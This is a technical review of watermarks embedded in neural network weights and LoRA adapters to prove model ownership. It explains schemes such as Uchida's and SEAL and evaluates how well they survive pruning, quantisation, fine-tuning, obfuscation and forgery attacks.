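# White-box model watermarks under removal, obfuscation and ambiguity attacks

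## What a white-box watermark is and how it can be attacked

A white-box watermark is a secret mark in a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in its activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from an input. The owner embeds the mark during training and keeps a secret key for reading it. If a suspiciously similar model turns up elsewhere, the owner applies the key to that model, and a readable mark is evidence of copying. A black-box watermark can be read from a model's outputs alone. The owner trains the network to give odd, prearranged answers to a secret set of inputs (the trigger set), then sends those inputs to a suspect service and checks the replies.

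Owners want such a mark because a trained network is expensive to make and costs almost nothing to copy. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to apply watermarking to neural networks, adapting it from images, audio and video. At the time, training a very deep image classifier took several weeks on the latest graphics processors, and researchers were already posting trained models online for others to build on. Training costs have since grown. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $40 million. A watermark does not prevent theft. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey and stress test of watermarks for image classifiers, see its value as a deterrent, because model theft is hard to prevent and easier to detect. An owner who gives each customer a differently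 marked copy can also trace a leak to a particular customer, a use that Uchida and colleagues already had in mind.

### From suspicion to the weights

Reading a white-box watermark requires access to the suspect model's weights, which a thief who rents out a stolen model over the internet has no reason to share. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) therefore proposes that the owner embed a trigger set as well as a white-box mark. The owner first queries the suspect model remotely with the trigger set and uses the results as evidence to gain access to the weights. A verifier, the third party who decides the dispute, then reads the white-box mark. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same order for schemes that combine both kinds of watermark, with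 law enforcement obtaining the weights.

Fan and colleagues' own tests show a weakness in the procedure. They trained one image classifier with a trigger set and another with a mark in its weights, then fine-tuned both (continued the training) on new images. The mark in the weights could still be read perfectly, but detection of the trigger set fell from 100% to 25% on one new task and to about 44% on another. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen copy may therefore destroy the evidence that would have justified inspecting its weights, even though the mark there is intact.

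### Writing and reading the mark

Embedding usually happens through the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

total loss = task loss + λ × watermark loss

The task loss measures how badly the network does its job. The watermark loss measures how far the hidden message is from being readable, and λ sets how much this loss counts. Adding the watermark loss does little harm because a large network has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, and it only has to steer training towards one that also carries the message. To read the mark, the verifier runs an extraction function, which selects certain weights or activations, transforms them with the key and returns a string of bits.

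Uchida and colleagues worked with a convolutional layer, which slides small blocks of weights, called filters or kernels, across an image. Suppose the layer has L filters, each of S × S × D numbers, where D is the depth of the layer's input. The verifier first averages the L filters position by position and flattens the resulting S × S × D block into a vector w. Averaging makes w independent of the order of the filters, which anyone can change by swapping two of them and rearranging the next layer to match. Next the verifier multiplies w by the key, a secret matrix with one column for each bit of the mark. (This follows Yao and colleagues; the 2017 paper uses rows, but the arithmetic is the same.) Each number in the product gives one bit, which is 1 if the number is zero or more and 0 if it is negative.

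For example, a watermark can be read from a toy layer with weights w = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1) using a key with columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

- Column (1, 1, 0): 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3, which is positive, so the bit is 1.
- Column (0, 1, 1): -0.2 + 0.1 = -0.1, which is negative, so the bit is 0.

The extracted message is 1, 0. Any vector of weights gives some bits, so the message is meaningful only if the owner chose it beforehand and then trained the weights to produce it. Training keeps the key fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce a watermark loss. The loss converts each product to a number y between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^-x), and sums the penalty -[b log y + (1 - b) log(1 - y)] over all the bits b. The penalty shrinks as a product moves further to the correct side of zero. If the owner of the toy layer had wanted the message 1, 1, a single step of gradient descent on this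 loss, with step size 0.1, would have moved w to about (0.54, -0.10, 0.15). The products would then be 0.44 and 0.05, giving 1 for both bits.

Uchida and colleagues put a 256-bit mark into one layer of an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The flattened average w had 576 entries, and the key consisted of random numbers, so each bit depended on every entry. They read every bit correctly, and the classifier's error on test images was 7.97%, against 8.04% without a mark. A simpler key, which tied each bit to a single weight, gave an error of 8.21% and left a visible bulge in the distribution of the layer's weights, which would reveal the mark to anyone looking for one. After the researchers set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, they still read every bit correctly, and at 80% they got two of the 256 wrong. The message should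 have fewer bits than w has entries, because otherwise training has more constraints to satisfy than entries to adjust.

Another experiment tested whether a watermark could be embedded by adjusting a trained network's weights directly, without further training. After a small adjustment, 32.4% of the watermark's bits were wrong. A larger adjustment made every bit correct but raised the test error above 10%.

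### How many wrong bits are too many

The bit error rate is the share of watermark bits read out incorrectly, and the detection rate is the share read out correctly. The worst result for an owner is a bit error rate of about 50%, which is what random guessing gives. In the 2017 experiments, the unmarked classifier had a bit error rate of 53.1%. Deciding whether a watermark has survived requires a threshold between 0% and 50% error. Lukas and colleagues count a watermark as retained if the share of matching bits reaches the scheme's decision threshold, and as removed otherwise.

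Yao and colleagues require a detection rate of 88.28%, or 226 matching bits out of 256, so that a stranger's key is very unlikely to pass by luck. If such a key yields random bits, the chance of at least 226 matches is the number of ways to make 30 or fewer mistakes, divided by 2^256. The paper puts this chance below 1 in 2^128. The exact sum is nearer 1 in 2^126, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. The calculation assumes that the claimant did not use the weights to choose the key. Yao and colleagues enforce this by requiring the message to be a hash of the key, because nobody can pick a key that hashes to a chosen value. The plain Uchida scheme has no such requirement.

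In the 2023 paper, Yan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the nine schemes they attacked, and these thresholds are much looser than Yao and colleagues'. They count Uchida's mark as removed only when the bit error rate passes 43.86%, and the thresholds for the nine schemes range from 34.50% to 46.26%. A copy whose extracted mark has 30% of its bits wrong therefore still counts as watermarked under these thresholds, but not under Yao and colleagues'. A loose threshold makes a successful removal more impressive, since the attacker has to scramble nearly the whole mark. It also makes a false accusation more likely, particularly with a short mark, because an unrelated network will sometimes fall under the threshold by chance.

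### Weights, activations and passports

Uchida's scheme is weight-based. It stores the message in the weights, so the verifier needs only the weight file. In an activation-based scheme, the verifier feeds the network secret inputs and reads the message from the resulting activations. DeepSigns, the best-known example, shifts the average activation for chosen classes of input until a secret projection of that average encodes the message. A passport-based scheme ties the watermark to performance, so the network does its task well only when the claimant supplies the right secret input or matrix, called the passport. These categories overlap, and Yan and colleagues describe passport schemes as a hybrid of the other two.

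### LoRA adapters

All of this grew up around whole networks, mostly image classifiers. Much of what people now share is smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a way of adapting a large pretrained model, the base model, without touching its weights. For a weight matrix W of the base model, training leaves W frozen and learns two thin matrices B and A, and the adapted layer uses

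W' = W + BA

If W has b rows and a columns, then B is b × r and A is r × a. The rank r limits how complex the change BA can be. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. GPT-3's layers are 12,288 numbers wide, so one full square matrix has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 together. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of the model's attention layers at that rank, which reduced the file they had to store from 350 GB to 35 MB.

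The pair B and A is called a LoRA adapter, and it is often the only part its maker owns, since the base model comes from someone else. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, count more than 100,000 adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. The problem of access is different for these adapters because their makers have already published the weights, and if a copier publishes them too, the verifier can download the file.

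Many older schemes do not fit an adapter well because they rely on parts it lacks. Uchida's method starts reading the watermark by averaging filters, but an adapter has only two plain matrices, B and A. Fan and colleagues' passports act on a scale and a shift that follow a convolutional layer, and an adapter has neither. Oh and colleagues say they designed SEAL because of this dependence on particular components. SEAL places a fixed secret matrix between B and A while they train.

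Read strictly, their claim that existing schemes support only such components goes too far. Uchida and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that their framework also applies to networks without convolutions, and multiplication by a secret matrix works on any list of numbers. Yao and colleagues embedded a weight-based mark in two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, while training them with LoRA at rank 4, and recovered every bit. On BLEU, a score for overlap with reference texts, the smaller model scored 69.59 with the mark and 69.36 without, and the larger one 67.73 against 68.7. So the reading step can be adapted. But averaging over filters protected Uchida's scheme against harmless reordering, and an adapter needs much more protection than that, because B and A are only one of infinitely many ways to split the product BA, and an attacker can choose another.

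### What the attacker changes

The attacker has a copy of the watermarked model, including its weights, and wants to use it without the owner being able to prove ownership. Attacks fall into three groups according to what the attacker alters.

A **removal attack** changes the model's weight values to erase the watermark while keeping the model useful. The attacker may prune the model (set small weights to zero), fine-tune it without the watermark loss, or overwrite the watermark by training in a new one. All three methods also change what the network computes, if only slightly.

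An **obfuscation attack** rewrites the network so that it gives the same output for every input but its weights have a different order, scale or number. A key made for the old arrangement then returns noise. Uchida and colleagues listed among their open problems the possibility that someone could change a network's layout, keep its function, and make the watermark impossible to detect.

An **ambiguity attack** forges evidence of ownership without changing the model. Fan and colleagues define it as successful if the attacker can derive a new key or message from the trained model, the forgery passes verification on the same weights, and the model still performs as it should. The forger reverses the owner's procedure of training the weights to fit a fixed key, instead training a key to fit the fixed weights. Both the owner and the forger can then pass verification.

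Yao and colleagues make a good argument for judging overwriting as removal, even though the attacker gains a new mark as well as damaging the old one. If the old mark survives, the owner can give the verifier a version of the model that contains only that mark, while the attacker has no version that contains only the new one, so adding a second mark achieves little unless the attacker also removes the first.

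Researchers classify these attacks differently. In *And Then There Were None*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022) recognise two families, ambiguity and removal. They count their own attack as removal, though it reorders, rescales and flips the signs of neurons without changing any output. The same group's 2023 paper also classifies an attack that inserts extra neurons as removal. Oh and colleagues list removal, obfuscation and ambiguity separately. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for treating obfuscation separately in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* They argue that rewriting the structure only moves the mark out of the verifier's reach, and they restore the old layout before reading the mark. Under Lukas and colleagues' definition, a mark that fails the threshold counts as removed, whatever the reason. The disagreement is over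 whether a verifier may repair a suspect model before applying the key. If so, obfuscation differs from removal, because only removal destroys what the repair would recover.

### What an attack costs

Nearly any mark disappears if the attacker is willing to ruin the model or train a new one. An attack matters when it is cheap, and Yan and colleagues (2023) compare attacks on four costs:

- lost fidelity: how much worse the model does its task afterwards
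- computing: how much training the attack takes, measured against training a model from scratch
- data: whether the attacker needs the owner's training data, or at least similar data
- knowledge: whether the attacker must know how the mark was embedded and read

Pruning needs no data or training, but it usually reduces the model's fidelity too much by the time it erases a white-box mark. Fine-tuning requires data and computing, and overwriting also requires knowledge. An attacker can also distil the model by training a new network to imitate its outputs, but this takes so much computing that the 2022 paper excludes it. Lukas and colleagues call an attack fast if it takes less than 25% of the time needed to train an unmarked model, and slow if it takes more than 75%. They let the attacker have labels for at most a third of a dataset like the owner's, because someone with more could train a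 model honestly.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each grants its attacker different means:

| Source | Data | Computing | Knowledge of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | varies by attack, at most a third labelled | unlimited, but timed | some attacks target a known scheme; key secret |
| Yan and colleagues, 2023 | none | almost none | none |
| Oh and colleagues | no original fine-tuning data | cannot retrain from scratch | scheme known, key secret |
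| Yao and colleagues | original training data | limited | marked layers known |

The papers disagree most about the last column. Both papers by Yan and colleagues treat overwriting as unrealistic, arguing that a thief would not know which scheme the owner had used. Oh and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. This stricter assumption is safer for judging a defence, since the schemes are published, often with code, and a thief can try them one after another. For judging an attack, it is better to assume the thief does not know the scheme, because an attack that works without that knowledge threatens more owners than one that needs it.

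## How SEAL hides a secret matrix in a LoRA adapter

Since an attacker can split an adapter's product BA in other ways, SEAL puts its mark between the two matrices, where it becomes part of the product. While the adapter trains, the adapted layer is

W' = W + BCA

The owner chooses C, a square r × r matrix, beforehand, and training never changes it. At rank 32, which Oh and colleagues use in most of their experiments, C has 1,024 entries. In one version they draw the entries at random from a normal distribution. In a demonstration they use a frame from a film clip, shrunk to 32 × 32 grey pixels, and partly recover it from an adapter after setting 10% of the weights to zero. *SEAL: Subspace-Anchored Watermarks for LLM Ownership* (2025) describes a different method, for whole language models.

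### Training with two secret matrices

The owner prepares two such matrices, C and C_p, and keeps both secret. For each training batch, SEAL picks one of them at random, places it between B and A, and updates B and A as usual. SEAL trains with only the task loss. It needs no watermark loss because the message is in the layer from the first step, and B and A have to adjust to it.

The gradient formulas show how they adjust. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full update BCA, so that each entry of G gives the effect of a small change in one entry of the update. The chain rule then gives

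gradient for B = G Aᵀ Cᵀ

gradient for A = Cᵀ Bᵀ G

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix, one with its rows and columns exchanged. The formulas for plain LoRA are the same without Cᵀ. If B starts at zero, as it does in plain LoRA, and training uses simple gradient descent, then B is always a sum of terms that each end in Cᵀ or C_pᵀ, depending on which matrix the program picked for that batch. A collects similar terms on top of its random starting values. Oh and colleagues call this entanglement. They recommend a full matrix because a diagonal C would only stretch or shrink each of the r dimensions, which an attacker could undo more easily.

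In experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion, B and A adjusted to the size of C. Oh and colleagues trained adapters with C at five scales, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 100. They then generated images with C left out and measured their similarity to the unadapted model's images, where 1 means identical. With the smallest C, B and A grew large to compensate, and the similarity for pictures of a cat was only 0.104. With the largest C, B and A stayed small, so the adapter did almost nothing without C, and the similarity was 0.998.

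A single secret matrix C would not constrain training much. If C is invertible, BCA can equal any update BA that plain LoRA could learn, because replacing B with BC⁻¹ turns BCA into BA. The main constraint comes from C_p. When B and A have full rank, BCA and BC_pA are different updates, and training has to find one B and one A for which both do the task well.

### Hiding the matrix in the published adapter

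After training, the owner wants to release a working adapter without revealing B, A, C or C_p. The owner first splits C into two factors by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as UΣVᵀ. U and V only rotate or reflect, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches each direction. One way to split C is to give each factor the square roots of the singular values, so that C1 = UΣ^½ and C2 = Σ^½Vᵀ. The owner then publishes

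B' = BC1 and A' = C2A

Since C1C2 = C, the product B'A' equals BCA, so the released adapter computes the same function as the trained adapter with C in place. B' and A' have the same shapes as an ordinary LoRA pair, so the adapter is no larger and no slower to run. The release does not include C_p.

A toy layer with three inputs, three outputs and rank 2 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the owner's private matrices are

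- B, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0)
- A, with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)
- C, with rows (2.4, -0.8), (3.2, 0.6)

The singular values of C are 4 and 1. Splitting it as above gives C1 with rows (1.2, -0.8) and (1.6, 0.6), and C2 with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The owner publishes

- B' = BC1, with rows (1.2, -0.8), (1.6, 0.6), (1.2, -0.8)
- A' = C2A, with rows (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Their product, the update to the base layer, has rows (2.4, 2.4, -0.8), (3.2, 3.2, 0.6) and (2.4, 2.4, -0.8). The entries of C are visible in the update only because the toy B and A are so simple.

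### Extraction

To read the mark, the owner takes B' and A' from the suspect adapter and computes

C_ext = B† B' A' A†

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that are not square. B is tall, and if its r columns are independent, then B† = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ and B†B is the identity matrix. A is wide, and if its r rows are independent, then A† = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ and AA† is the identity. In an untouched copy, B'A' = BCA, so someone who holds the private key, B and A, can recover the watermark C by multiplying B'A' by B† on the left and A† on the right.

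In the toy layer, B† has rows (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying by it averages the first and third rows of the product and keeps the second. A† then averages the first two columns and keeps the third. The result is exactly C, with rows (2.4, -0.8) and (3.2, 0.6). If a thief's fine-tuning raised the top left entry of the product from 2.4 to 2.5, the same steps would return 2.425 instead of 2.4 and leave the other three entries unchanged. Small changes to the adapter therefore cause small errors in the mark. The calculation uses only the product B'A', so a thief cannot change the result by splitting the same product into different factors.

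Oh and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether the extracted matrix is unrelated to C, rather than counting wrong bits. They count the mark as found if the p-value, the probability of a match at least this good by chance, is below 0.0005. On the language model LLaMA-2-7B, the test covers 163,840 entries, or 1,024 for each of the 160 weight matrices that the adapter changes. With so many entries, a faint resemblance is enough. A correlation of about 0.008 would pass a plain correlation test on that many independent entries. A tiny p-value therefore shows that a trace of C remains in the adapter, but the extracted copy may still be badly distorted.

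Oh and colleagues advise against using extraction to settle a dispute, because someone who knows the scheme can invent a B, A and C that pass it. They reserve it for an owner checking whether a suspect adapter is a copy.

### The fidelity check

For a dispute before a third party, Oh and colleagues use C_p. The claimant hands over B, A, C and C_p, and the verifier

1. checks that BCA equals the suspect's B'A'
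2. runs the task with C between B and A, then again with C_p, and compares the scores
3. accepts the claim if the two scores differ by no more than a threshold

The owner trained B and A to work with both matrices. Oh and colleagues argue that a forger cannot produce a second working matrix without retraining the adapter. The section on forging passports examines this argument.

They set the threshold from their own adapters' scores on commonsense questions:

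| Base model | Score with C | Score with C_p | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 82.2 | 82.7 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.2 | 87.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 76.3 | 76.6 | 0.3 |

Each threshold is the gap between the two scores, so the genuine adapter passes by construction. The strictness of the check depends on how well training happened to balance the two matrices. On Mistral, a forger passes even if the two scores differ by 3.7 points. The genuine Gemma adapter has no margin, and could fail if the verifier used different test questions and measured a gap of 0.4.

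The first step causes a more serious problem because it requires exact equality. A thief who fine-tunes a copy even slightly changes the product B'A', and the verifier then has to reject the true owner. In the toy layer, the change from 2.4 to 2.5 would be enough. In Oh and colleagues' tests, extraction could still detect C after fine-tuning, but they tell third parties not to rely on that check. Allowing some tolerance would help the owner but also make forgery easier.

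### Does the matrix spread the update out?

Oh and colleagues also argue that the mark should be hard to remove because SEAL's updates have a flatter spectrum than an ordinary adapter's, meaning that their singular values are more even. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) found that most singular values of trained LoRA updates are close to zero and that a handful dominate. Each singular value σ contributes σ² to the squared size of the update, so anyone can discard the small ones and change the update very little. In SEAL, C mixes the directions when the layer computes its output, and Cᵀ redirects the gradients during training. An attacker who cuts out a few directions to destroy the mark would then damage the adapter's performance too.

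The SEAL paper offers an intuition, not a proof, about what C may do. Under simple gradient descent with step size η, one update to B changes the product BCA by -η G Aᵀ CᵀC A. The factor CᵀC gives more weight to the directions that C stretches most, and a random square matrix stretches some directions many times more than others. On its own, this factor would make the spectrum less even.

SEAL's evidence for a flatter spectrum is a plot of -log σ for the 32 largest singular values of every matrix that the adapter changes, with one curve for LoRA and one for SEAL. Multiplying all the singular values by the same number shifts a curve sideways without making the update flatter. The plot also pools all the matrices, so a wide curve may reflect differences between them. Stable rank, which *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning* (2025) uses for a different purpose, would avoid both problems. It is the sum of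 the squared singular values of one matrix divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03, while four equal values give 4, whatever their size. Even a clearly flatter spectrum would show only that an attacker cannot reduce the update's rank without losing much of it. Testing whether the watermark survives requires attacks on it, such as the pruning and fine-tuning tests in the next section.

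### What the mark costs

Oh and colleagues say they observed no loss of performance with SEAL. Their main evidence comes from eight tests of commonsense reasoning, on which they compared plain LoRA with two variants of SEAL, one of them using a C drawn from a normal distribution. They adapted five open language models at rank 32 and averaged the accuracy over three training runs:

| Base model | LoRA | SEAL, lower-scoring variant | SEAL, higher-scoring variant | Learning rate, LoRA | Learning rate, SEAL |
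|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 81.67 | 82.73 | 83.78 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 84.98 | 85.60 | 86.56 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 85.10 | 85.94 | 88.02 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Gemma-2B | 78.43 | 77.55 | 78.68 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.07 | 84.84 | 87.85 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The higher-scoring variant beat LoRA on all five models, by up to 2.9 points. The lower-scoring variant beat LoRA on the three LLaMA models but scored below it on the other two.

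It isn't obvious why a watermark would improve a model, and differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could also explain the gains. On four of the five models, Oh and colleagues trained LoRA at ten times SEAL's rate. On Mistral, the only model where the rates were equal, one variant gained 0.8 points and the other lost 2.2.

Other research suggests that the choice of learning rate can greatly affect comparisons between LoRA methods. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten of them and concluded that badly chosen learning rates had made many improvements on LoRA look better than they were. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested methods at a range of learning rates. At a very low rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 52.82 for plain LoRA. But plain LoRA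 beat most of the variants when each method was compared at its best rate.

Neither study tested SEAL, and using a lower learning rate for SEAL is not unfair in itself, because multiplying by C changes the size of each step. For a 32 × 32 matrix whose entries have variance 1, CᵀC is on average 32 times the identity, although AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, cancels part of this effect by rescaling gradients. A fair comparison would search for the best rate for each method separately. Oh and colleagues list a single rate per method for each model, so we cannot tell from the table whether SEAL improves on a well-tuned LoRA or only on a badly tuned one.

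Two other results in the same paper weaken the claim further. In a test of different ranks on Gemma-2B, plain LoRA at rank 32 averaged 73.75, against 78.43 in the main comparison. If the baseline can move by almost five points, a gain of one or two points means little. The published adapter also contains C, not C_p, and in the fidelity check the adapter with C beat LoRA only on LLaMA-2-7B, and only slightly (82.2 against 81.67). It scored lower than LoRA on Mistral (84.2 against 87.07) and Gemma (76.3 against 78.43).

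SEAL trailed LoRA most in visual instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions about images. Oh and colleagues adapted LLaVA-1.5-7B at rank 128 and averaged the scores on seven benchmarks. They describe SEAL's 63.1 as comparable to LoRA's 66.9, but SEAL was behind on every benchmark, by 0.4 points on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, and by up to 6.2 on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. Training the whole model without LoRA gave 66.5, so the gap between SEAL and LoRA was much larger than the gap between LoRA and full training. SEAL's learning rate was again a tenth of LoRA's, which may explain some of the loss.

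The remaining tasks showed almost no difference. For text instruction tuning, GPT-4 rated the LoRA model's answers 5.83 out of 10 and the SEAL model's 5.81, with the same learning rate for both. In image generation, the scores for how well a picture matched its prompt and its subject were equal or 0.01 apart. The results support "little or no loss" on these two tasks and probably on the LLaMA models, but not as a general claim.

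SEAL also takes 63% longer to train than LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, at 19.6 hours against 12.0. The extra multiplication cannot explain this, because a 32 × 32 matrix adds less than 1% to the adapter's arithmetic in a layer 4,096 numbers wide. DoRA, a LoRA variant that rescales the columns of the whole adapted matrix, took 18.5 hours. SEAL may be slow for the same reason if its code builds the full matrix W + BCA at every step. Combining SEAL with DoRA took 27.8 hours and scored 81.88, against 81.98 for DoRA alone. The owner spends this extra time only once, and it does not affect users of the adapter.

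### What the attacker lacks

Oh and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the scheme but not B, A, C or C_p, lacks the original training data and cannot retrain the adapter from scratch. They argue that withholding the data is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle because the data is not part of the scheme. They add that a SEAL adapter looks like any other, so a thief must first guess that it carries a mark. This gives the owner little protection, since a thief can treat every adapter as if it were marked.

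The assumption about retraining is weaker for adapters than for whole models because adapters take little computing power to train. Oh and colleagues trained their text instruction adapters in about two hours on one A100 graphics processor. Their image adapters took about 15 minutes per subject on four consumer graphics cards, using four to six pictures of the subject. The owner's main protection is therefore that the thief does not have the data. This protects an adapter trained on private pictures or documents, but not one trained on a public dataset such as Alpaca, which Oh and colleagues used for their text instruction tests, because a thief could download the same data and train an unmarked adapter.

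## Removing a watermark by changing the weights

A thief can try to erase a mark by pruning the model, fine-tuning it, rounding its weights (quantisation) or overwriting the mark with a rival one. Only overwriting targets the mark, while the other three change the weights without regard to the owner's key, which is the main reason marks often survive them.

Suppose one bit of a watermark depends on the sum of 10,000 weights, each multiplied by +1 or -1 according to the key. If the owner's training moves every weight by a small amount e in the direction that strengthens the mark, the sum moves by 10,000e. An attacker without the key changes the weights in directions unrelated to those signs, so most of the changes cancel. If each weight moves by d at random, the sum moves by only about 100d, because random changes add up like the square root of their number. To reverse the bit, the attacker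 has to change each weight about 100 times as much as the owner did, and the model may stop working before then.

A random change to the weights scrambles a watermark more easily when many bits share the same weights. Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into 576 averaged weights. The change that embedded them had to satisfy 256 sums at once, so it was larger than a change for one bit would be. For b bits in n weights, a random change starts to scramble the mark once it is about √((n - b)/b) times as large as the smallest change that could have embedded it. With 576 weights and 256 bits, the ratio is only 1.1. The classifier tolerated the owner's change during training, so it can probably tolerate another of the same size if the attacker also trains it.

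Yao and colleagues ran the most complete recent comparison of weight-based marks under these attacks. They tested their own scheme, NeuralMark, against Uchida's and two later ones. GreedyMark stores its message in the most important weights and uses no secret key. VoteMark adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. Yao and colleagues count a mark as lost when the detection rate falls below 88.28%.

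### Pruning

A pruning attacker usually zeroes the smallest weights because removing them affects the model least. These weights also contribute least to the sum behind each bit, so this kind of pruning flips few bits, as Uchida and colleagues found in 2017. Random pruning changes the sums more. Zeroing a random 60% of the weights shrinks each sum to roughly 40% of its original size, with some noise, but the sign, which determines the bit, usually stays the same.

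Yao and colleagues pruned the marked layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, at random. They had trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where it scored 76.34% before pruning. NeuralMark averages blocks of weights before multiplying them by the key, and they also tested a version without this step:

| Share of layer set to zero | Accuracy, with averaging | Detection rate, with averaging | Accuracy, without averaging | Detection rate, without averaging |
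|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.86 | 100 | 71.82 | 90.62 |
| 60% | 43.88 | 99.21 | 57.50 | 78.51 |
| 80% | 9.85 | 99.21 | 16.14 | 69.92 |

At 80% pruning the classifier's accuracy was below 10%, but the verifier could still read 99% of the bits. Without averaging, the mark fell below the threshold between 40% and 60% pruning, but the classifier was already losing much of its accuracy. Uchida's scheme and VoteMark also withstood random pruning well. GreedyMark did worse, which Yao and colleagues attributed to its dependence on a few important weights.

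Language models give similar results, though the tests provide less evidence of how useful the pruned models were. In *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) marked 50 rows of the embedding table, the matrix that turns each word or word fragment into numbers. They pruned Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B by 10% to 90%. At 10%, they detected nearly every mark. Above 30%, accuracy on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, dropped so far that they considered the falling detection rate irrelevant.

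Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, put four 32-bit marks one after another into OPT-1.3B, a small open language model. They read all four perfectly after zeroing 20% or 40% of the weights at random. At 60%, two marks were intact, one had a detection rate of 97% and the fourth 84%. They did not report how well the pruned models worked, so it is unclear whether the models would still have been useful to a thief.

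### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels, so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A 4-bit format has 16 levels. People quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, so a thief may damage a watermark without intending to.

Rounding has little effect on a sum over many weights. Each rounding error is at most half a step (the distance between two levels), and typically about 0.29 of a step. Over 10,000 weights the errors mostly cancel and leave a total of about 29 steps. If the owner nudged every weight by 1% of a step, the sum moved by 100 steps. The nudge survives rounding on average because it pushes about one weight in 100 to the next level.

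Zhang and colleagues recovered all four of their marks perfectly after reducing the weights of OPT-1.3B to 8 bits. At 4 bits, they recovered more than 90% of the bits in each mark. Guo and colleagues started from 16-bit models and detected every mark at 8 and 4 bits, except on Gemma-2B at 4 bits, where the version of their scheme that gives each customer a separate mark had a detection rate of 84%.

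### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that improve the new task, and these directions usually have little to do with the watermark key. How much it damages the watermark depends on how far the weights move, which in turn depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

In their main fine-tuning test, Yao and colleagues gave each marked classifier a fresh final layer and trained the whole network on a new dataset for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). They then repeated the test but froze everything except the marked layer and the final layer, which forced the marked layer to absorb more of the adaptation. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 was the hardest case for most of the marks. The table gives detection rates in percent:

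| What the attacker trained | Network | NeuralMark | Uchida | GreedyMark | VoteMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | AlexNet | 100 | 92.18 | 98.82 | 96.09 |
| Whole network | ResNet-18 | 100 | 97.26 | 100 | 98.04 |
| Marked layer and final layer | AlexNet | 100 | 74.21 | 97.65 | 80.07 |
| Marked layer and final layer | ResNet-18 | 100 | 70.31 | 82.42 | 71.87 |

Every scheme, including Uchida's from 2017, kept its mark when the attacker trained the whole network. Training only the marked layer removed Uchida's mark and VoteMark's on both networks. Yao and colleagues call the second attack a failure because it damages the classifier. It did so on ResNet-18, where the copy marked with NeuralMark scored 49.77%, compared with 71.67% when the attacker trained the whole network.

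But the loss of accuracy was sometimes much smaller. When the attacker moved a ResNet-18 with Uchida's watermark from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, training only the two layers reduced the detection rate to 85.93% and gave an accuracy of 89.35%, against 93.29% for training the whole network. An attacker might well accept a loss of four points to remove the watermark.

The default fine-tuning rate in these tests was 0.001. At 0.01, ten times higher, NeuralMark's detection rate after a move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was 96.87%. Without its averaging step it was 81.64%, and the mark was lost. Zhang and colleagues pushed the rate further on a language model:

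| Learning rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 90.625% |
| 0.001 | 81.25% |
| 0.01 | 78.125% |

They accept a mark at 75%, so even the last row passes. They report no accuracy for these models, and a rate of 0.01 would probably ruin a language model, so that result probably doesn't matter.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples for five epochs. To detect a mark, they compare each of the 50 marked rows with results from random keys and count the rows that rank in the top 20%. They require 30 such rows, and chance would give about 10. In the single-owner version, at least 38 rows still qualified on every model after 100,000 examples. The lowest count was 32 rows, on Gemma-2B with separate marks for each customer, after 10,000 examples. The same setting gave 41 rows after 100,000 examples, so the low count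 was probably due more to a weak mark than to damage from fine-tuning.

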